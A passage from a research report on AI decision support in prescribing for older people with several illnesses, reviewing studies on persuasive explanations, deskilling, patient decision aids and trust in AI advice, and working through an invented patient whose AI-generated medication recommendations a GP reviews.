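The researchers also planted the errors, and other language models may be good at spotting planted errors but would be less useful against a mistake they all tend to make. If every model follows guidelines and recommends restarting a frail patient's preventive medicines, the light will be green even if that advice is wrong for the patient. Agreement between models also can't show whether the advice fits what the patient wants. The method is worth testing on real prescribing errors, such as those the clinician found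 in the NHS evaluation.

### Explanations that persuade

Another common proposal is to have the system explain its recommendations so that the doctor can check its reasoning. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students in China. The students were choosing medicines, although the paper describes the decisions as diagnostic. In each of 15 cases, a student divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and then divided the points again. Some students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. Accuracy was measured as the share of points on the correct drug.

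GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. Students who saw an explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than those who did not when GPT-4o was right, and 4.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations made GPT-4o more persuasive either way, probably because a language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

An example shows how this produces false certainty. Suppose a student gives atorvastatin a 30% chance of being the right drug, and a system that is right 73% of the time recommends it. If the system's errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, the student's confidence should rise to:

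**(0.30 × 0.73) ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) = 82%**

Khanna and colleagues calculated that when the recommendation was right, students with explanations changed their minds as if the system were 88% accurate. With that figure, the formula puts the student's confidence at 93%, so the remaining doubt falls from 18% to 7%. When the recommendation was wrong, students still treated the system as 79% accurate.

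On average, the explanations produced a net gain of about 3.3 points because GPT-4o was usually right. If the benefit of explanations when a system is right and the harm when it is wrong stayed the same size for other systems, explanations would help on average whenever a system was right more than 44% of the time. The system in the NHS evaluation was fully correct for 46.9% of patients, which would put it near that threshold, though the two studies measured correctness differently.

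Explanations also affected some students differently from the average. The more competent students who had a realistic sense of their own uncertainty gained only 3.6 points from explanations and lost 12.4 when GPT-4o was wrong. Showing percentages next to the recommendation did not protect students either. When GPT-4o was wrong, students lost 6.6 points from explanations with percentages and 3.1 from explanations without them.

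Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead than students. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI system was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1% if it gave a written explanation and by 14.6% if it gave only its answer. Wrong explanations misled physicians much less. Physicians were not clearly more accurate with explanations than with the answer alone, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

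An explanation is probably most useful when it contains something the doctor can check. For example, a doctor can check "Stop naproxen because her blood pressure has risen since she started it" against the readings in the patient's record. A fluent paragraph on the general risks of painkillers would sound just as convincing if her blood pressure had never changed.

### One alternative or several

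An influential experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir suggested that doctors are more likely to stick with the existing plan when they have more alternatives. When offered one alternative, 47% of physicians chose it, but when offered two, only 28% chose either. Designers of decision support could reasonably conclude that they should show as few options as possible.

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with 402 American primary care physicians. Each physician read two cases. In one, a patient with back pain had asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory painkiller instead. In the other, the plan was to refer a patient with hip arthritis to a surgeon, and the alternative was to make the referral and also try a new anti-inflammatory.

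| Chose an alternative to the existing plan | One alternative offered | Two or more offered |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Hip arthritis | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% |

Physicians picking at random could explain some of this, but not all of it. A longer list of alternatives leaves less chance of picking the existing plan at random, so if physicians had only been picking at random, the share choosing an alternative in the back pain case would have kept rising as the list grew. Instead, it was 55.2% with two alternatives, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four.

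A second option could therefore help against algorithm aversion by making doctors more willing to leave a habitual plan. It would not necessarily help them catch errors, because Altinger and colleagues made every option reasonable, including the existing plan. If a system offered two bad alternatives to a good plan, the same effect might lead more doctors to choose a bad one. The alternatives were also all drugs of one type. A list of three anti-inflammatories would give the 79-year-old woman with 12 medicines no real choice. A more useful list would include a different kind of painkiller and the option of no painkiller.

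### Does regular use wear away skill?

Doctors need skill to notice a mistake, and regular use of AI might gradually erode that skill. The usual explanation, described in *Ontological deskilling*, is that doctors who hand a task to a machine lose the repetition and correction that kept them good at it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) distinguishes this deskilling of experienced doctors from "never-skilling", in which trainees never develop the skill because the system does the difficult part for them.

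The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight possible polyps on the screen, and researchers can switch it off to see how well the doctor does without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study that measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. In that study, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The 1,443 procedures came from two periods, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

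A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
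|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group had clearly improved or worsened. The odds ratio for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with about 0.73 for the fall in Poland. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely among these doctors, though a smaller one is possible.

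The Norwegian result is not entirely reassuring either. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. Most of the doctors had used AI for only about 100 procedures. Another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality, but it was retrospective and included only six doctors.

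The evidence that AI erodes skill is therefore mixed even for colonoscopy. It applies only loosely to treatment decisions, because finding polyps depends on attention and a trained eye, while reviewing 12 medicines depends on knowing the drugs, reasoning about how they interact and talking to the patient. A doctor who lets a language model draft every review may get less practice at recalling the drugs and working out their interactions, but could use the time saved to talk more with the patient.

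Clinicians can also learn from AI advice. Those at Penda triggered fewer red responses as they got used to the tool. It is unknown whether they would have kept this up without it, or whether doctors who regularly ask language models about treatment become worse at deciding alone. Any loss of skill might appear first among younger doctors, who have had the least practice without AI.

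## How do these tools change what patients know, choose and do?

Patients also use software themselves, in the waiting room or at home before telling a doctor about the problem. The oldest tools made for patients are decision aids, which help people choose by setting out the options, their likely results and the values at stake. Most are booklets, videos or web pages without AI. Researchers have tested decision aids in more than 200 trials, which provide a baseline for judging newer tools.

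Suppose a 78-year-old woman uses an aid to decide whether to keep taking a statin. She may learn more about how many heart attacks the drug prevents. Her choice may fit better with what she cares about, whether or not the aid changes it. The aid may also affect whether she is still following her plan months later, and her health. A trial can show a gain on one of these outcomes and nothing on the others. If she learns a great deal and keeps taking the tablets, that is a good result if she wanted them all along.

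### Decision aids without AI

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the latest Cochrane review, combined 209 randomised trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean a general leaflet or nothing.

| Outcome | Trials | Effect of a decision aid (95% confidence interval) |
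|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 107 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 25 | 1.94 times as many people (1.61 to 2.34) |
| Choice fits the person's informed values | 21 | 1.75 times as many people (1.44 to 2.13) |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 21 | 0.72 times as many people (0.59 to 0.88) |
| Regret about the decision | 22 | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) |
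| Length of consultation, if they used the aid during it | 8 | 1.5 minutes longer (0.8 to 2.2) |

The gain in knowledge is well established, but Stacey and colleagues are only moderately confident that aids help people make choices that match their values, because few trials measured this. If 30 in 100 people make such a choice without an aid, a ratio of 1.75 means that about 53 would with one. Because the measure concerns informed values, some of that gain may be the gain in knowledge counted again.

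Regret hardly changes. That is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that aids don't push people into choices they later wish they had not made.

The effect of decision aids on patients' choices varies by decision. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 19 trials, found no significant association between using an aid and choosing to be screened. For knee surgery, some aids have been associated with more operations and others with fewer.

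A decision aid can help more patients get the option that suits them without changing how many take a drug, so researchers who only counted prescriptions would conclude that it had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 would want a certain drug if they fully understood it. Without an aid, 50 people take the drug, but only 30 of them are people who would want it, so 60 of the 100 end up with the option that suits them (30 who take the drug and 30 who don't). With an aid, 50 people still take it, but 40 of them are people who would want it, so 80 end up with the option that suits them (40 who take the drug and 40 who don't).

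Much less is known about what happens later. Stacey and colleagues call for more research on costs and on whether people stick to the option they chose.

The benefit of an aid also depends on what patients would have received without it. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* reports a 2025 trial in which women with the aid felt no less conflicted about the decision than women who received good standard care. Both groups felt about equally well informed. In two similar trials where the comparison group received a proper leaflet, the aid improved knowledge but did not reduce conflict.

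A decision aid normally deals with one decision. The 79-year-old woman with 12 medicines would need 12 aids, which would add 18 minutes to her appointment at an extra minute and a half each. Added together, they would also overstate her total benefit, for the same reason that separate guidelines do.

### Forecasts for knee surgery

An AI-based aid can give patients individual estimates in place of the average figures in a booklet. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports an early trial at a university clinic in Texas with 129 patients who had advanced knee arthritis and were considering a knee replacement. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the trial at the same university with 201 patients.

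Everyone in both trials received educational material about arthritis and its treatments. The AI group also answered questions about their preferences and received a personal forecast of the chance that surgery would bring a worthwhile improvement and the chance of a serious complication. A model trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had a knee replacement made the forecast from facts such as the patient's age, weight, other illnesses and current knee function.

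Patients rated how much lasting pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. The report showed these answers beside the forecast, which was calculated without them, and the patient and surgeon weighed the two themselves. Keeping them separate is sensible because a patient's wishes should not alter the estimated chance of an infection.

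| | 2021: AI aid | 2021: education only | 2025: AI aid | 2025: education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision process, out of 100 | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Gave the top score for shared decision-making | 88% | 53% | 68% | 59% |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| Received the treatment they preferred | 76% | 64% | 91% | 76% |
| Knee health at last follow-up, out of 100 | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |

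Scores for the quality of the decision process improved clearly in both trials. These scores come from patients' answers to five questions, such as whether anyone offered them a choice and asked what they wanted, so they describe the conversation rather than whether the decision was wise. The other measure of shared decision-making improved clearly only in the 2021 trial. In the 2025 trial, patients with the AI aid had less regret after six to nine months, and more of them received the treatment they preferred. The researchers left the knowledge test out of that trial, partly to spare patients 19 more questions, so it can't show whether patients learned anything from the forecast.

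In both trials, a larger share of patients had surgery with the AI aid than without it, though neither difference was statistically significant. Across the two trials, 41 of 170 patients with the aid had a knee replacement (24%), compared with 22 of 160 without it (14%), and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The aid probably led to more operations, possibly because it forecast only the results of surgery. A patient who reads that she has a 75% chance of improving after an operation also needs to know her chance of improving with exercise and painkillers, which the model did not estimate.

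The 2025 result for knee health is surprisingly large. After adjusting for differences at the start, the AI group scored 22 points higher. The extra operations cannot explain a gap this large. About ten more people in every 100 had surgery, so even if each extra operation had taken a knee from the worst possible score to a perfect one, the average would have risen by only ten points. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients became more engaged and kept to their plans better, but they did not measure adherence. Patients knew which group they were in and rated their own knees. One of the two surgeons had helped to develop the tool, and the university has a royalty agreement with the company that sells it. The finding needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

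Jayakumar and colleagues describe two Canadian trials of a similar idea, both by Bansback and colleagues, that had less impressive results. In the first, an online aid with a personal forecast improved the quality of decisions, mainly because patients knew more. In the second, the aid did not clearly reduce regret or improve satisfaction or quality of life.

The patients in Texas were also very different from those who most need a medication review. Their average age was about 64, they had few other serious illnesses, and all were fit enough for surgery.

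### Language models as decision aids

A decision aid built on a language model could ask about the patient's situation in ordinary conversation, but testing is at an early stage. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) describes a feasibility study in a form of arthritis that begins in childhood. The tool seemed to help patients prepare for appointments and think about what they wanted from treatment. Specialists rated most of its output as acceptably safe, but its treatment recommendations often differed from theirs. The specialists also disagreed with one another to varying degrees, so it is hard to say how many of these differences were errors by the tool.

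Research on this question is thin. Giorgetti and colleagues' review includes six experimental studies. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) cites another review, of 39 publications on AI in planning care with patients, which were too varied to produce a combined estimate of effect. It concludes that the evidence supports "cautious interest" but not a general claim that AI improves shared decisions.

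### Patients with several conditions, and older people with cancer

The closest work to this report's central case is *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, for which Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people with at least two long-term conditions, half of them aged 70 or over. Each participant received a printout from a prototype and a story about "Janet", an invented patient with several illnesses who needed an antidepressant. The prototype showed how each drug might affect her depression, her other conditions and measurements such as blood pressure.

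Most participants liked this comparison, which single-disease guidelines leave out. Some thought it would remind a hurried GP about a patient's kidneys. But one 71-year-old man asked what eGFR (a measure of kidney function) meant, and several people doubted that a ten-minute appointment would leave time to discuss the output. Others worried that the GP would feel pressured to follow the algorithm, or that the real purpose was to save money.

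None of the participants used the tool for a decision of their own, so the interviews show what patients might accept, but not whether they would learn more, choose differently or take their medicines more reliably. The forecasts for Janet were based on her health, conditions and medicines. If she cared more about staying alert than about her weight, she and her GP would have to take that into account themselves.

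Older people with cancer face equally difficult choices, often between a longer life and fewer side effects. Cancer is the most common specialty in the research that Giorgetti and colleagues reviewed, but good trials of AI-based aids in older patients are still lacking. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* that ordinary decision aids for cancer had mixed results, depending on whether patients received them by telephone, on paper or online. The trial in The ASCO Post suggests that an aid that only helps patients state their preferences may not change their treatment.

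### Do patients notice bad advice?

All of these tools rely on patients being able to judge what they read. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability with 150 questions that the public had sent to doctors on a health website. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered the same questions, and four physicians sorted its answers into more and less accurate ones. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing where they came from.

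| Source of the answer | Readers who judged it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, more accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, less accurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers accepted the less accurate AI answers about as readily as the doctors' answers. In a separate experiment, people who tried to tell the two sources apart were right about half the time, the same as guessing.

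This was more reasonable than it sounds, partly because the doctors' answers were hasty forum posts, some of them hard to follow. Other physicians, who rated all the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI. The "less accurate" label also covered answers that the physicians were merely unsure about. The readers were mostly under 50 and only imagined being the patient, so they had less reason to check than someone who was ill. Even so, 87% is uncomfortably close to 95%. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier for patients to spot.

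A good explanation can make lay people less accurate when the AI system is wrong. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), explanations in the *Nature Medicine* study of skin photographs raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the system was right. Accuracy fell by about 21% when it was wrong. On those figures, such advice would help lay people on average only if the system was right more than about 62% of the time. A good modern system may well manage that for common skin conditions, but the NHS evaluation suggests that it is a demanding standard for reviewing an older person's medicines.

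The same study found that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI system when they saw its answer before forming their own view. A patient who asks a chatbot before an appointment sees its answer first. If the patient opens the consultation by reporting that answer, the doctor also hears it before forming a view. A GP could reduce the problem by asking about the symptoms before asking what the chatbot said.

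Patients may also receive AI advice without realising it, because some health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor is supposed to check each draft. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which primary care physicians reviewed drafts that contained errors. More than half of the physicians failed to find and fix them all, and between 35% and 45% sent a faulty draft without editing it. The patient sees only a message from a doctor, and so has even less reason to question it.

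### When the chatbot and the doctor disagree

An AI system can also lower trust in the doctor. Chen, Sun and colleagues (*When AI Disagrees*, 2026) gave 135 American adults an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", who was really a language model playing a doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

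When the AI disagreed with the doctor, participants felt that the medicine was less certain, and they then trusted the doctor less. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong in people who already thought machines were more accurate and objective than humans. When the AI agreed, the recommendation seemed more credible but the doctor seemed lazier. Penn State's account, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's abstract is more reliable.

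The experiment involved a mild problem and a doctor the participants had just met. Lower trust can also be reasonable. When the choice is close, as it was for the patient with a 2% yearly risk of stroke, a patient who sees two sources disagree learns correctly that neither option is clearly better.

Disagreement is more worrying when it always runs in one direction. A chatbot may stick to guidelines even for a frail patient, as the system in the NHS evaluation sometimes did. A patient whose doctor has just suggested stopping a statin might then read at home that she should keep taking it, and conclude that the doctor was giving up on her. Penn State reports that Shyam Sundar, who worked on the Dr. Alex experiment, suggests doctors explain why a system might disagree, for example because its data came from people unlike the patient. That explanation will often be correct for someone with five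 illnesses.

People with an established doctor may react differently. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, an interview study, patients compared the chatbot's answers with what their physician had told them and trusted the chatbot less when the two conflicted. Other evidence suggests that most people still want a clinician involved. Wadley reports in *The algorithm will see you now?* that American adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI in scenarios where a clinician was present. In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (2026), a survey, people said that chatbots helped them understand their symptoms and decide whether to see a doctor, but many added that a chatbot should never replace a professional diagnosis.

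Landrum and colleagues (2026) found that people sceptical of medical authority may view AI advice more favourably. These patients are presumably also the least likely to tell their doctor they used a chatbot, or to accept a correction.

These findings cover what people say about trust. It would be more useful to know whether patients who arrive with a chatbot's advice leave with a better treatment plan, and whether they follow it. We can't learn this from interviews and surveys, because people who consult chatbots differ from those who don't. Researchers could randomly assign patients to prepare for a medication review with a chatbot, with an ordinary decision aid or with neither, then check what they were taking six months later.

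### People who need help to decide

Many older people who take several medicines read with difficulty, have some cognitive impairment or depend on a relative to make decisions. The trials include these groups unevenly.

People with little schooling are fairly well represented in the Texas research. About half of the patients in the 2025 trial had a high school education or less, half were Hispanic, and the educational material was written in English and Spanish at about a 12-year-old's reading level. The overall results were good, but they are averages, so they do not show whether patients who found reading hard gained as much as the rest. Dullabh and colleagues warn that patients who are not used to finding health information online may feel less in control after using such tools, and that some may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

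A conversational aid must also understand the patient, not just be understood. Someone who says "my water tablet" may confuse a system that expects the name of a diuretic. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* tested an aid for choosing antidepressants on simulated patients whose wording was deliberately varied. This is an easy way to find some failures before real patients encounter them, but a language model's imitation of a confused patient may be easier to understand than a real one.

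These studies mostly leave out people who cannot consent. Both Texas trials required informed consent. Spurway and colleagues excluded anyone who lacked the capacity to consent or had a terminal illness. Carers were eligible for their interviews, but the researchers recruited none. Requiring consent protects patients from research they don't understand, but it also means that nobody learns how the tools work for them. Many people with mild dementia can still say whether pain or dizziness bothers them more, even if they could not follow a table of risks.

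Research on ordinary decision aids has done somewhat better. Cochrane's reviewers accepted trials in which adults were deciding for a family member, but their main results do not report these trials separately. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, a 2016 review, deliberately included aids for relatives of older people who could no longer decide. *Measuring decision aid effectiveness for end-of-life care* covers 43 studies, five of them about dementia. OPTIMIZE, the brochure trial, enrolled people with cognitive impairment, which shows that a large trial can include them.

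A relative who decides for a patient also needs a different kind of aid. The Texas tool included a question about how much surgical risk patients would accept. A daughter who answers that question for her mother may give her own view without realising it. A better aid might include questions about what her mother used to say about hospitals, which tablets her mother tries to refuse, and what her mother still enjoys. Nobody has shown that an AI-based aid of this kind would lead to choices closer to what the patient would have wanted.

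## Which steps of the decision need the clinician or the patient?

Mrs Hall is an invented patient. She is 82, lives alone, and has heart failure, atrial fibrillation, type 2 diabetes, moderate kidney disease and painful arthritis in both knees. She has fallen twice in three months. Above all, she wants to stay in her own home.

Her GP's record lists eleven medicines. Six are for her heart and circulation: apixaban (an anticoagulant), bisoprolol (a beta blocker), ramipril (an ACE inhibitor), furosemide (a diuretic), amlodipine (for blood pressure) and atorvastatin. Gliclazide and metformin are for diabetes. The other three are omeprazole, paracetamol and zopiclone, a sleeping tablet. An AI system reads the record and returns six recommendations:

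1. Stop apixaban, because she falls and could bleed.
2. Stop omeprazole, because the record gives no reason for it.
3. Stop zopiclone tonight, because it can cause falls.
4. Stop gliclazide, because it can lower her blood sugar too far.
5. Double the furosemide, because her ankles are swollen.
6. Start dapagliflozin, because it treats heart failure and also helps with diabetes and kidney disease.

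All six look reasonable from the record alone. During the review, the GP and Mrs Hall carry out only one of them immediately and as written.

### Where the steps come from

Several published methods cover this kind of appointment, though they were not written with AI advice in mind. NICE's *Recommendations* on multimorbidity advise doctors to consider a review of the whole patient for anyone who is frail or falls, or who takes 10 to 14 regular medicines. Mrs Hall meets both criteria. In the review, the doctor explains its purpose, asks how the illnesses and treatments affect daily life, establishes the patient's goals, reviews the medicines and agrees a plan.

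*The Ariadne principles* (Muth, van den Akker and colleagues, 2014) centres on realistic goals shared by doctor and patient. The group developed the principles over 14 months, starting from a workshop of 19 experts from six countries. No patients took part, and the method was untested when it was published.

Spanish researchers later did so in MULTIPAP, which improved prescribing more clearly than the other trials described earlier. According to *How to Improve Healthcare for Patients with Multimorbidity and Polypharmacy*, the method did not clearly change quality of life, hospital admissions or how involved patients felt. On one of the two questions about involvement, about 94% of each group already gave a good answer, leaving little room for improvement. The patients were at least eight years younger than Mrs Hall, and prescribing improved less for those who lived alone.

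The Scottish Government's *Polypharmacy Guidance* for 2026 to 2029 describes the seven-step review used in Scotland, which begins by asking what matters to the patient. The government reports that in a programme of 6,481 such reviews, clinicians and patients accepted 94% of the recommended changes, and the average number of medicines fell from 12 to 11. That acceptance rate is far higher than software achieved in the polypharmacy trials, but the programme was not a randomised trial, and many of the changes were small, such as giving the patient information.

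The most recent guideline on stopping medicines is Australia's *Deprescribing in Older People* (Quek, Reus Perello and colleagues, 2026). It contains 185 consensus-based recommendations and 70 good practice statements, developed by 72 experts, including consumer representatives. Trial evidence supports some of these methods as whole packages, but most of the individual steps rest on expert opinion.

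The Scottish review starts with the patient's goals, whereas the method from Australia's college of general practitioners (RACGP) starts with the list of medicines. Either order can work as long as the goals come before anyone ranks the options. Mrs Hall's review starts with the list because a pharmacist can check it with her before she sees the GP.

### Check what she actually takes

In SPPiRE, the Irish trial described by McCarthy and colleagues, GPs booked a double appointment and asked patients to bring in all their medicines. The medicines Mrs Hall brings in include ibuprofen, which she buys at the supermarket and takes most days for her knees. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, especially alongside apixaban. It can also make the body retain fluid, which worsens heart failure, and damage kidneys that are already weak. It is probably the most dangerous drug she takes, and the AI system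 had no record that she took it.

The box of paracetamol is nearly full because she thinks it does nothing. She takes furosemide every day, but on the three days a week she goes to a lunch club, she waits until six in the evening so she won't need a toilet on the bus.

Software can compare the GP's list with hospital letters and the pharmacy's dispensing records, and it would detect how seldom she collects paracetamol. A chatbot could ask her beforehand about anything she buys in shops. But only she can answer, and she may not think of ibuprofen as a medicine until somebody sees the packet.

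The pharmacist also weighs her. She is 62 kg, down from the 71 kg recorded four years ago. The right dose of apixaban depends on age, weight and kidney function, and at 82 she would need the lower dose if she weighed 60 kg or less. A program using the old weight would approve the current dose without warning that it might soon be too high.

If the medication list after the review exactly matches the one on the screen, with no over-the-counter medicines and no missed doses, probably nobody asked the patient what they actually take. The advice to reconcile lists this way is based on expert consensus. SPPiRE included a check of the patient's bag of medicines in its review but did not test it separately.

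### Find out why each medicine is there

Searching old letters is tedious for a doctor but easy for a language model, provided the letters are in the system. A scanned discharge letter from nine years ago shows that a hospital started Mrs Hall on omeprazole after a bleeding stomach ulcer, but nobody entered the ulcer as a coded diagnosis. A person with that history who takes an anticoagulant has a good reason to protect her stomach, so the second recommendation no longer applies.

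The amlodipine dose is less well justified. A hospital doctor doubled it last winter, when Mrs Hall was in pain after a fall and her blood pressure was high. Her ankles began to swell a few weeks later, and another GP increased her furosemide. This looks like a prescribing cascade, in which a doctor mistakes a side effect for a new problem and prescribes for it. The Scottish Government gives nearly the same example, in which a diuretic is prescribed for swelling caused by a drug of amlodipine's type. Doubling the furosemide again, as the AI system recommends, would extend the cascade.

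Software could put the prescriptions in date order and point out the sequence. It could not determine whether the sequence explains the swelling, because heart failure and ibuprofen also make ankles swell. The GP examines her and finds that her lungs are clear and the veins in her neck are not swollen, which makes worsening heart failure less likely.

Several of her drugs lower blood pressure, so the GP also needs to know which of them have another purpose. *Deprescribing antihypertensive drugs in frail older adults* advises checking for other uses, such as treating heart failure or atrial fibrillation, before stopping a drug. Bisoprolol and ramipril also treat her heart failure, but amlodipine only lowers her blood pressure, so it is the one to stop.

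Mrs Hall can explain why she takes zopiclone. A doctor prescribed it two years ago, in the month her husband died, and it has been on repeat prescription since. The Scottish Government says that, for most people, such drugs are suitable for three to four weeks at most.

Someone then has to take responsibility for changing another doctor's prescription. Both the Scottish guidance and the RACGP list reluctance to do this as a common reason patients stay on unnecessary medicines. The GP rings the heart failure nurse, who agrees about the amlodipine.

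A note that reads "no indication recorded, stop" or "on repeat, continue" shows that somebody skipped this step. The evidence that the step helps is thin and indirect. In MULTIPAP, the share of patients with at least one medicine that lacked a proper reason fell by about eight percentage points when doctors had the training, with no clear fall in the other group.

### Establish her goals and her outlook

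"I want to stay at home" is a clear wish but too general to use for ranking six recommendations. Muth and colleagues suggest asking patients which outcomes they least want as well as which they most want. The GP therefore asks Mrs Hall what she thinks would force her to leave. She fears another fall at night. Both of her earlier falls happened around midnight on the way to the toilet, and after the second she lay on the floor until morning. She also fears a stroke like the one that put her sister in a nursing home, and no longer managing the stairs. She doesn't mind how many tablets she takes.

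That last answer matters because a doctor might assume an 82-year-old on eleven medicines wants fewer. Muth and colleagues warn doctors to watch for their own unspoken preferences and say their principles should sometimes lead to more treatment.

The GP also has to judge how frail she is. NICE suggests simple tests, such as whether a person takes more than five seconds to walk four metres or rates their own health at 6 or less out of 10. Mrs Hall takes seven seconds. Her upper blood pressure reading is 118 when she sits and 94 when she stands, and she feels dizzy. Software can estimate frailty from the diagnoses in her record, but it could not have found this drop because nobody had measured her blood pressure standing up.

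She probably has years to live. *Deprescribing preventive medications in older adults with advanced frailty* suggests that guidelines could endorse stopping statins in people with less than a year to live or with severe dependency. Neither applies to her, so the decision about stopping atorvastatin can wait for a later review. If she asks how long she has, the GP should be the one to tell her and to explain how uncertain the estimate is.

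Mrs Hall's daughter is in the waiting room and would like her mother to move into a care home. NICE advises doctors to ask patients whether and how they want their family involved. Mrs Hall wants her daughter to hear the plan but not to help choose it, so the GP talks to Mrs Hall alone first.

A language model could suggest questions and record Mrs Hall's answers in her own words. If her notes contain targets for blood sugar and blood pressure but nothing in her words, that suggests nobody asked about her goals. The advice to start from the patient's goals is based mostly on expert consensus, supported by the non-randomised studies of Patient Priorities Care. Bower (2014), in *Better management of multimorbidity*, welcomed the Ariadne principles' emphasis on shared goals but saw the difficulty of setting those goals well as one of the main obstacles to the principles.

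### Rank the recommendations against the goals

*The importance and challenges of shared decision making in older people* describes the Ariadne method, in which the doctor and patient first agree on which problems matter most, then choose among the treatments for those problems. Mrs Hall's most important problems are falls at night, strokes, hospital admissions and her knees.

| AI recommendation | What the review found | Decision |
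|---|---|---|
| Stop apixaban | A stroke is what would most likely end her life at home | Continue, and stop ibuprofen to lower the bleeding risk |
| Stop omeprazole | She once had a bleeding ulcer | Continue |
| Stop zopiclone tonight | She took it before both falls | Stop, but gradually |
| Stop gliclazide | She feels shaky and sweaty before lunch, and her sugar control is tighter than she needs | Stop now |
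| Double furosemide | Amlodipine or ibuprofen probably caused the swelling, and she already gets up at night | Reject, and stop both likely causes |
| Start dapagliflozin | It could help keep her out of hospital, but it increases urine and can lower blood pressure | Decide once her blood pressure has recovered |

The advice about apixaban shows most clearly why the patient's goals have to be established before the options are ranked. The AI system was right that falls make bleeding more dangerous. But Mrs Hall fears a stroke more than a bleed, and the calculation for anticoagulants showed that a patient with those priorities will usually do better on the drug.

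The GP could enter the new facts and run the system again, which would probably produce a better list. The GP would still be wise to check that the order had changed, since language models often mention a patient's preference without changing their advice much. Muth and colleagues made a similar point about older software in 2014, calling alerts useful but "incomplete without a judgment of their clinical relevance".

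The system's six recommendations did not include the most urgent change, stopping ibuprofen. They also did not address her knees, because her record listed a paracetamol prescription but no complaint. If the final plan only accepts or rejects each recommendation in the system's order, nobody has decided which changes matter most.

Good trial evidence supports dealing with the most dangerous drugs first. The Scottish Government describes DQIP, a trial in 34 Scottish practices. Software picked out patients with risky prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers or drugs such as aspirin, and doctors were trained and paid to review them. High-risk prescribing fell by 37%, and emergency admissions fell by 34% for bleeding in the stomach or gut and by 27% for heart failure.

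These results are much better than those of the broad medication reviews, perhaps because DQIP concentrated on a few drugs that often cause hospital admissions. The training and payments may have mattered as much as the software. A search of prescriptions would not have found ibuprofen bought at a supermarket.

### Make one change at a time

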